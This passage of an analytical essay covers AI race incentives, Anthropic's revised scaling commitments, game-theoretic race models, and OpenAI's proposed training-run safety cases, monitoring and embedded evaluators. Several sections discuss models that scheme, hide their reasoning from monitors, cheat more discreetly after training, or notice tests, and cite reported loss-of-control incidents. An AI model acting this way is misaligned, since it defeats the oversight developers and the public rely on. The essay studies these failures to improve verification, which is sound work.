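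In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also lists what it thinks the whole industry should do, and makes some promises that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
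| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments of this kind | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

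The list contains no promise to delay when a close rival has weak safeguards. That is probably the most common situation now, since according to Mathur, Amodei says that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. The addition means something, since the company did pause some work that summer, but outsiders can't hold it to a promise only to consider pausing.

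Zvi Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He asks how far Anthropic broke its promises and how far it had benefited from people who acted on them, though he thinks it was right to be open once it had decided not to keep them. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the change, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had said in the policy that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He grants that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

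A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier explanation of such commitments, which said developers would delay "if needed". The reader thought it would be odd if this had meant, without stating it, "unless others don't".

The warning in the text means Anthropic didn't simply break its word. But someone who joined the company because of the pledge, and whom nobody corrected, has a fair complaint. Even if competition justified the change, Anthropic would still owe a comparable sacrifice in some other form and a serious effort to get binding rules for everyone, as Murphy and Caney would ask.

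### A game with two developers

Whether it pays a developer to verify often depends on how likely its rival is to do the same. Suppose there are two developers, each of which can either verify its models or race. The table gives the payoff to each developer, with your own first:

| | Rival verifies | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You verify** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **You race** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers do best if both verify, but a developer that verifies alone does worst. Suppose the outcome is worth 4 to a developer if both verify, 3 if it races while its rival verifies, 2 if both race, and 0 if it verifies alone. If the chance that the rival verifies is p, verifying is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Verifying is therefore better only if p is above two thirds. Two developers that would both like to verify may still race if each thinks there is only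 a 60 per cent chance that the other will verify.

Trust is one remedy, and reducing the loss from verifying alone is another. If the lone verifier got 1 instead of 0, verifying would yield an average of 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and p would only have to exceed one half. A government could do this by buying only from developers that verify. A fine of 1 on any developer that raced would instead lower the original threshold to one third, provided somebody could detect the racing.

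Delaying a model alone may already cost a company less than it fears. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced in November 2026 that it was delaying its next model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This is weak evidence, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and the delay was short, and Amodei described the company's delays as costly, according to Scripps News.

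This kind of game is called an assurance game or stag hunt. People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma instead. It would be one if the payoff for racing against a lone verifier were 5 instead of 3. Racing would then be better whether the rival verified (5 against 4) or raced (2 against 0). Each developer would race even if it were certain that the other would verify, although both would be better off if both verified. A one-off agreement to verify would therefore need penalties to hold. In an assurance game, each developer only needs to be confident enough that the other will verify.

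Whether AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on what they expect to gain by winning the race with an unverified system. An executive who thinks such a system could kill everyone, including its makers, has little to gain from winning that way. One who thinks the danger is exaggerated may see a prisoner's dilemma. Convincing executives that the danger is real could therefore mean they no longer face that dilemma.

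The payoffs measure what is in a developer's interest, which may not be what it owes. A developer that cared about its rival's payoff as much as its own should verify whenever p is above one sixth. The table leaves out the public, and counting harm to them would usually strengthen the case for verifying. It would weaken the case only if Anthropic were right that a lone pause leaves the public less safe.

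### What models of the race assume

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled the AI race as a contest between simulated developers that copy whichever strategies earn the most. A developer that ignores safety works s times as fast as a safe one and avoids the cost of precautions. But it also has a probability r of suffering a disaster that wipes out its gains. If the race is short and the final prize is much larger than the income along the way, there are three possible results:

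- If r is below 1 − 1/s, the developers do better as a group by ignoring safety, and they learn to ignore it.
- If r is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), they would do better if all were safe, but ignoring safety spreads anyway.
- If r is above 1 − 1/(3s), safety is better for the group and it spreads.

If ignoring safety makes a developer 50 per cent faster, the boundaries for r, the probability that an unsafe developer loses its winnings, are about 33 and 78 per cent. An all-unsafe group finishes s times as fast as an all-safe one (here s is 1.5) but keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − r, so it does better when s(1 − r) is greater than 1, which is true below the lower boundary. Above the upper boundary, safety is the better choice for a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

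Racing would spread in the two-developer game under that even-odds test, because its average payoff is 2.5, compared with 2 for verifying. The averages would be equal if a developer that verified alone got a payoff of 1.

The model's main weakness for this purpose is that "the group" includes only the developers. At a 30 per cent chance of disaster, ignoring safety is the better outcome in the model because faster progress makes up for the developers' losses. Han and colleagues found similar results when competitors share the damage, but that version still leaves out people outside the race, whom a catastrophe could also kill. Including them would greatly shrink the range in which ignoring safety is best for everyone, and might eliminate it.

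Two follow-up papers study possible remedies. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) reports that it doesn't help to add developers that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. In a short race, a rival that ignores safety from the start probably gains a lead that they can't close. This is discouraging for promises that depend on what competitors do. Penalties that slow unsafe developers can work, but they may also hold back harmless risk-taking. Rewards for safe developers avoid this problem.

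*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers that choose whether to promise to be safe and are punished only if they break that promise. In the model, this produced more safety than punishment alone when the group needed it, without holding back developers that had promised nothing. The White House accord resembles this arrangement, but it does not punish developers that break their promises.

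### How people behaved in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant ran an imaginary company that competed against one other company. In every round, each company chose either Safe, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and every round after that had a one in five chance of being the last.

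The company that got furthest won 100 units of game money, and the two split the prize if they tied. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the company's share of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The 60 per cent group faced a game much like the two-developer game. If we ignore the small payments for each round, two players who always chose Safe would win 50 units each, and two who always chose Unsafe would average 20 each. If one always chose Safe and the other always chose Unsafe, the Safe player would average 0 and the Unsafe player 40. A player choosing between these two plans should therefore choose Safe only if the chance that her rival will do the same is above two thirds. In practice, players could also change course during the race.

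Fernández Domingos and Han expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and expected their general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The results supported neither hypothesis. They then looked for other patterns and found that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had just done so. In the kind of analysis they had planned, this effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

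The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. But this result was barely statistically significant, and it wasn't significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and their rival had chosen Safe, being ahead, if anything, made the player more likely to choose Unsafe again.

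These findings justify another experiment, designed in advance to test the effect of falling behind. We can't infer from them how an AI company would act, because the players were strangers competing for small sums. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so nobody faced the moral problem of whether to endanger other people to keep up.

### The American and Chinese talks

Amodei objects to a pause mainly because of authoritarian rivals, but according to Mathur, he estimates that China's models are six to 12 months behind American ones. If he is right, the American companies could all pause for two months and keep most of their lead. Competition with China is therefore a better argument against a long halt than against a short joint pause. An American company that pauses alone, however, can lose ground to its domestic rivals even if the pause is short.

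After President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The United States calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Amodei welcomed the reporting channel but wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports.

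A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit what either country may build or let either inspect the other's data centres. If the two countries are in an assurance game, talks could still help by making each more confident that the other would hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would need an agreement with penalties. Either way, each government would want a way to check what the other was doing.

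### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Researchers could test the factual premise of the replacement argument by comparing the release dates, hiring and chip orders of Anthropic's rivals before and after Anthropic announced its delay. The argument for staying in the race would be stronger if the rivals sped up and took Anthropic's customers, and weaker if they slowed down too. One six-week delay couldn't prove much, but embedded evaluators at several companies could collect the same information each time a developer held back.

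Evidence that rivals copy burdensome safeguards would support the Race to the Top. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it lets a new model help with research is a useful test because the wait slows the company down. If other leading developers adopted a similar wait within a year and cited Anthropic's, that would be much stronger evidence than another published framework. Researchers would also need comparable records of breaches from each company to show that the supposedly careful one was safer.

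A conditional promise could help show whether developers prefer joint verification to racing. Each would commit to verified development, but the commitment would take effect only once all its main rivals had signed and inspectors could check them. The Montreal Protocol similarly came into force only after it had been joined by countries responsible for at least two thirds of the world's consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controlled. A developer that prefers joint verification would risk little by signing. One that refused might be hoping to race while its rivals held back, but it might also doubt that inspectors could detect cheating.

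Such evidence could settle whether a careful developer makes the public safer by staying, but not whether George should take the job, because people who agree about the consequences still disagree about that. Most of the public argument between Anthropic and its critics is about consequences, though, and a company that bases its case on them should help outsiders check them.

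## How much verification is enough to proceed

Developers will agree to wait for verification only if they trust the checks to catch dangerous models and cheating rivals. No check will catch all of them, so someone has to decide how good the checks must be before work goes ahead.

### What a safety case for a training run contains

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the documents would ideally amount to a safety case. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for years, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each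 new level of ability brings new complexity.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what OpenAI thinks a developer should do, under three headings:

- **Alignment training.** The developer keeps training from rewarding the model for cheating. AI agents and human reviewers clean up the training data, and the automated graders penalise attempts to hack the test environment. The developer also tracks whether the model can tell when it is being tested, and sets levels at which this blocks further work.
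- **Containment.** The developer trains the model in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. It uses versions of the model from partway through training to attack the sandbox and every service the model can reach, and then closes the gaps they find.
- **Monitoring.** A live system looks for misaligned actions, alerts someone on call and can pause the run automatically. The developer stores records of what the agents did where nobody can alter them, so that investigators can rely on them later.

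These are precautions, and a safety case also needs an argument that they are enough. Apollo Research, a lab that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is due to examine such an argument at OpenAI. As Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), it will assess four claims:

1. Training did not encourage the model to subvert its developer's intentions.
2. Strong tests, including attacks by experts, do not bring out subversion.
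3. The model has not attempted subversion while staff were using it.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

The third claim depends partly on the fourth. If a model can hide its reasoning, its record inside the company may look clean even if it has attempted something harmful. A critic could notice this weakness without using the model if OpenAI published the argument.

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must also pass a safety review before staff use it for practical work, and another before release. An internal advisory group may look at these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI therefore still writes the case and decides whether to accept it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz doubts that even the full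 proposal would be enough but thinks it would be a huge improvement on current practice.

### How a safety case differs from a proof or a passed test

Unlike a mathematical proof, which derives its conclusion from axioms, a safety case relies on evidence about the world, so a new observation can defeat it and competent reviewers can disagree about how strong it is. Engineers can prove some things about software, such as that a filter blocks every address on a list, but they can't prove that the list covers every route a capable agent might find.

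A passed test is one piece of evidence that a safety case might use. Suppose a model fails to produce a workable plan for a biological weapon when testers ask for one. To conclude that the model is safe to release, the developer has to assume that:

- it has thought of all the serious ways in which the model could do harm
- the test task is a good guide to what the model could do for a real attacker
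- the testers got the best performance the model is capable of.

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett of MIRI (not Matthew Barnett, who argues against delay) and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and justify such assumptions. They think developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well, so a regulator that insisted on good justifications would have to reject many models. If it required only a passed test, it would approve models on assumptions that nobody had examined.

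A test result also applies only to the version tested. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests and had arranged testing that confirmed the fix in the launch version. But the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complains that the public had to rely on OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

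Even a thorough test of the final version may come too late to reveal scheming, in which a model hides that it is pursuing its own aims. An early version might cheat openly before further training teaches it to cheat more discreetly. Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders to assess the training run, including earlier versions of the model, the rewards it received and how the developer responded to warning signs.

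### When a model's written reasoning is less reliable

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors check it for signs of misbehavior. A model that writes down a plan to cheat is fairly easy to catch. If it cheats without writing the plan down, the monitor can judge it only by its actions. A model penalized for writing about cheating might learn to stop writing about it and cheat anyway, so OpenAI's guidelines would hide the reasoning from the automated graders that decide a model's reward.

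OpenAI says it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment" to prevent harm during training, so it depends heavily on containment and monitoring. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found models harder to monitor as they become more capable. The evidence for safety may therefore get weaker as the danger grows, and a developer that can make a good safety case for this year's model might not be able to make an equally good one for next year's.

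On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the industry set limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before crossing a limit. The first limit would focus on whether the developer could monitor the model reliably. To decide when a model has reached a limit, Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests.

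Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a basis for setting a limit. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that labs can't easily compare their figures and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published perplexity figures for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. A limit that only the developer can measure would fall short of verified safe development.

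### Six ways to check whether others comply

Even if governments agreed on which training runs were safe enough, they would still need to know that nobody was secretly conducting a forbidden one. Baker and colleagues call their six methods for checking this "layers", because each could compensate for weaknesses in the others. They designed the methods for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

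| Layer | How it would work | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Needs research | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research, though some versions could fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
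| Sensors in data centres | Instruments such as power meters show how much computing took place, and trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work | Needs research, but could fit existing chips | Both sides have to trust the computers that repeat the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to start | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Nearly ready | Some people lie well |
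| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Agencies already have these methods | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone. But a treaty signed soon would have to rely mostly on people, which works better against some violations than others. A company with 3,000 staff would struggle to keep a forbidden project secret, but 30 committed people in a military laboratory might manage it. Baker and colleagues also want limits on the monitoring, which could leak secrets or concentrate power.

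### Where inspectors can replace technology

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly find that the vast majority of the technical methods they examined need years of research, but that inspectors who can enter a data centre can often do the same job.

The easiest task for inspectors is locating the AI chips. Future chips might prove their location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, because a quick response would show that a server was close. But someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Inspectors could instead visit data centres now, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. These visits wouldn't reveal secret sites, so Scher and Thiergart would also track chips from the factory, which is practical because few companies make them.

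It is harder to check that known chips aren't carrying out a large training run, because a camera can't show what a chip is calculating. One method is to account for all the computing time. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its owner can show what 6.9 million of them were for. If a forbidden run takes 1 million chip-hours, the unexplained 300,000 are too few for one that month, but four such months would be enough. To test the owner's records, inspectors would have to repeat some of the work on computers that both countries trusted, which would be difficult to arrange.

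Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips. For example, a site might divide its chips into groups of 128 and give each group an outside connection that can carry written answers but not the much larger amounts of data needed to train a model across many groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's code.

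A more ambitious idea is to attach a tamper-proof processor to each chip, which could save copies of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed the design of network taps, the layer that includes these devices, as an open challenge.

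The third task is to confirm that a country has tested the model it actually uses. Secure areas inside chips could let inspectors run agreed tests without copying the model, but existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined state. Closer access might help inspectors confirm that they had the right model, though the test could still be a poor one. Scher and Thiergart say that, ideally, states might have to approve a safety case before dangerous development went ahead. They use limits on computing instead because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough.

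The parties to a treaty signed now could verify the location of declared chips fairly well, their use less well, and the safety of the resulting models only poorly.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

Within one country, outsiders can also check a company by working inside it. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, the first of his three steps for pacing, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI that day. Altman promised the evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

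This would have been a large change. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that it had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account before publication. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent only six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

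On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting out what would make embedded evaluation credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI companies don't own them, give them other significant business or make payment depend on what they find.
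- **Variety.** Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise and lets them disagree in public.
- **Openness.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak freely to the company's board.
- **Protection.** Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unwelcome findings, and evaluators can count on their funding continuing.
- **Access.** For the purposes of the evaluation, evaluators see what the company's own highly privileged employees see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties. They can also talk to staff in private.

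OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine, and the terms vary a great deal:

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | To find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to |
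| METR | To look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later, under a preliminary agreement, to assess its monitoring | Versions of the model from that run, with records of its training and monitoring. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | To judge how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December, without payment. Access to a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, and to selected tests |
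| Goodfire | To study what happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

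The publication terms are further from what the letter asked for. Its signatories would let a company remove only what it must to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and would put a time limit on the process. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover almost anything an embedded evaluator learns. Transluce also can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, although such models can do harm before release, as the July breaches showed. The board's safety committee will get the full findings. Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

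Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning, readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. OpenAI isn't allowed to ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions limit its conclusions.

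OpenAI has good reasons for some secrecy. An attacker could use a report on a weakness that engineers haven't yet fixed, and rivals would like to know how OpenAI trains its models. But the company has an interest in how disputes over redactions are settled, so an outside arbitrator would judge them better than its executives or a committee of the Foundation's board.

Critics mostly welcome the assessments but deny that they meet Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI acknowledges METR's work will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. Mowshowitz considers the four assessors well chosen and their work valuable, though he thinks Goodfire's part looks much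 like contract work. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation. But the AI Evaluator Forum already had a standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to report the conditions it worked under. An industry standard may also come soon, since Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body for safety standards by early 2027.

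The critics are right about the pledge. Still, the agreements improve on the terms METR had in June, because Transluce has editorial control and can report OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, although they haven't settled the details. California may get further with the lawsuit it filed against OpenAI in November, because a court can order a company to hand over documents that it would never show an evaluator it had invited. The state's attorney general alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

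### What a clean report is worth

If inspectors find nothing wrong, how confident should we be that nothing is wrong? Suppose that one developer in five breaks the rules. An inspection catches 80 per cent of the violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. With 1,000 developers (far more than there are, but it makes the numbers easier to follow), the results would be:

| | Flagged | Clean report | Total |
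|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Keeps the rules | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 800 developers with clean reports, 40 are violators, so the chance that a developer with a clean report has broken the rules is 5 per cent. The same calculation in probabilities is:

P(violation | clean report) = (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05

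A clean inspection report reduces the chance of a violation from 20 per cent to 5, but the result depends on how common cheating is to begin with. If half of all developers broke the rules, the same report would leave a 17 per cent chance of a violation. In the table, a fifth of the flagged developers have done nothing wrong, so a flag should normally lead to a closer look before anyone imposes a penalty.

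A second inspection helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first's. It would catch 32 of the 40 remaining violators and wrongly flag 38 of the 760 honest developers. Of the 730 developers with two clean reports, 8 (1.1 per cent) would be violators.

But suppose the first inspection missed those 40 because they do their forbidden work at secret sites and inspectors visit only declared ones. A second inspection of the declared sites will miss all 40 again. If it again wrongly flags 38 honest developers, the 762 that pass will include 40 violators, so the chance that any one of them is a violator is still just over 5 per cent. Ten more visits to the same sites wouldn't lower it.

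A weaker method that misses different violators would do better. Suppose a whistleblower programme exposes only half of the developers with secret sites and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of the honest ones. Of the 742 developers not accused, 20 would be violators, or 2.7 per cent. This is why it matters that Baker and colleagues' verification layers are largely independent, and why the three that rely on people are worth having even if better technology arrives.

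The same reasoning applies to the four assessors at OpenAI. They have different expertise and will examine different things, which should help. But if OpenAI controls what they can all see, they may miss the same problems, and a fifth assessor on the same terms would probably miss them too. Someone who could read the company's messages might add more, even with less technical skill.

### Who should carry the burden of proof

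Whether a 5 per cent chance of a violation is acceptable depends on what a violation could do. Suppose one violation in a hundred causes an accident. A developer with a clean report then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing one. If the accident would cost $10 million, the average loss is $5,000, and a second independent inspection that would catch four-fifths of the remaining violators is worth about $4,000. If the accident would cost $1 trillion, the same inspection is worth about $400 million. The standard of proof should therefore rise with the potential harm, at least when the checks cost the same and delay no great benefit.

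OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) already works like this to some extent. It requires systems with High capability to have sufficient safeguards before release, and systems with Critical capability to have them during development as well.

A burden of proof has two parts: the duty to produce evidence and the risk of losing if the evidence is inconclusive. Developers should bear the duty to produce evidence because they hold the records, and people on every side of the debate could accept that. Who should bear the risk is more controversial because so much of the evidence about AI is inconclusive.

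Supporters of a halt think that the developer should lose, and they set the standard very high because everyone could die.

Supporters of pacing would require developers to prove that their work is safe only at certain thresholds. Below those, work could continue unless somebody showed that it was dangerous. At the highest thresholds, their position is close to that of people who support a halt. OpenAI now says that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, "unless and until it can be done safely", as Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports. But the standards OpenAI proposes would not automatically lead to licences or compulsory approval, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Developers could therefore still decide for themselves whether their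 work is safe enough to continue.

People who think that delay wrongs those alive now would put some of the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop the work, and ask for evidence that a delay will reduce risk enough to make up for the harm it causes. They can accept that the standard of verification should rise with the harm a model could do, but they would count the harm of waiting too. On their view, holding back a model that could cure a common cancer requires stronger evidence than holding back one that writes advertisements.

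Those who want to share the costs fairly would put the burden on the companies that profited while checks were weak, and would help small developers meet it. They would also give the people exposed to the danger a say in setting the standard. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, and engineers can't determine by testing which risks other people should have to accept.

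The most reasonable standard depends on whether people could correct a mistake. If a faulty model could be withdrawn before it did much damage, work can go ahead under monitoring, and critics should have to show why it must stop. If the harm would be permanent and widespread, the developer should have to persuade an outsider before proceeding. Even then, it should be possible to say what evidence would be enough.

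Measuring how well the checks work could settle some of this disagreement. A regulator could ask a few developers to hide a harmless training run, or to plant a flaw in a safety case, and count how many of these the inspectors and reviewers find. OpenAI and METR have already stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring. Such trials would replace the invented figures of 80 and 5 per cent with measured ones. Over several years, regulators could also compare the safety cases that reviewers accepted with how the models later behaved.

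If reviewers found nearly all the planted flaws and the models they approved caused no serious harm, it would be harder to argue that no developer can meet the burden of proof. If they missed many, the case for stopping would be stronger, provided researchers used the time to improve the checks. Good results might still not hold for a much more capable model, especially one that could tell it was in a trial. Trials also can't settle how to weigh deaths caused by delay against risks that people never agreed to take.

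## Whether wrongs on the way can rule out an end state

A society might wrong people in order to get very reliable checks on AI. Suppose a government suspects that some engineers are secretly training forbidden models, and it jails 500 people without trial, many of whom did nothing wrong. Ten years later, inspectors can enter every large data centre, they catch nearly all false safety claims, and hardly anyone cheats. The jailings were a transitional injustice, meaning an injustice that people commit or knowingly leave in place while moving to a better arrangement. It is less clear whether the jailings also count against the inspections.

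### Four ways a wrong can count

Someone who thinks they do could be making any of four claims:

- **Wrongs are a filter.** If the government could get the inspections only by jailing innocent people, it should not have aimed for them.
- **Wrongs are a cost.** The jailings count against the plan, but a good enough result can outweigh them.
- **Wrongs leave a debt.** The new arrangement is acceptable only if it includes repair, such as clearing the engineers' names and paying them for the time they lost.
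- **Wrongs persist.** The agency that jailed the engineers now runs the inspections and can still jail people without trial, so the injustice has become part of the result.

In *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004), Allen Buchanan held that a goal for reform should be feasible, meaning that it fits human nature and the resources people have, and accessible, meaning that there is a practical route to it from here. It should also be morally accessible, meaning that people can reach it without committing unacceptable wrongs. Simmons's reading of Rawls leads to a similar result. If every step of reform has to be permissible, reformers can't adopt a goal that no permissible steps lead to.

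People often mean something like this when they call a proposal infeasible. Guillery gives the example of anarchism in *The concept of feasibility and its role in moral and political philosophy*. Critics who say it isn't feasible usually mean that people could not abolish the state and also keep one another safe, rather than that they could not abolish it at all.

The cost claim owes much to Juha Räikkä's *The Feasibility Condition in Political Theory* (1998), which discusses the moral costs of changeover, the wrongs and losses involved in moving to a new arrangement, however good that arrangement is. A reformer who thinks only about costs would accept jailing the 500 people if it prevented enough deaths and no gentler plan would do as well.

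Buchanan's filter differs from the cost claim only if "unacceptable" means more than "not worth it". It does if there are things nobody may do to people whatever the benefit, such as jailing those known to be innocent.

The claims also apply at different times. The filter is advice for people choosing a goal. Once the inspections exist, it is not a reason to abolish them, because that would put everyone back in danger and would not give the engineers back any of the time they lost. Someone who objects to the inspections ten years later has to argue that the government still owes the engineers something, or that it still holds the power it abused.

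### Whether means must resemble ends

Some reformers also demand that the means resemble the end. On this view, people who want a democracy should run their own movement democratically, and people who want AI companies to be open with outsiders should not plan their reforms in secret.

A transition can justifiably lack features that its end state should have. A just society would be peaceful, but people may fight a despot to get one. Secrecy can be defensible too. In *When does a process of transitional justice qualify as just?* (2019), the philosopher Colleen Murphy notes that the apartheid government and the African National Congress held secret talks before the settlement that ended apartheid. Both sides regarded talking as weakness and betrayal, so open talks might never have begun. American and Chinese officials could have similar reasons to discuss inspections privately, even if they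 were planning a very open regime.

Defenders usually answer that the means need only respect the values behind the ideal. Barrett objects that the ideal then explains nothing. Jailing people without trial is wrong because everyone has a right to a fair hearing, and a just regime would give everyone a hearing for the same reason. The right explains both judgements, and we can recognise it without describing a perfect regime.

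This is a good objection to the moral version of the demand, but the demand also has a practical version. Officials who spend ten years jailing suspects without trial may not know how to run an inspectorate any other way. This is a prediction about how wrongs persist, which people can test by looking at what such agencies did later.

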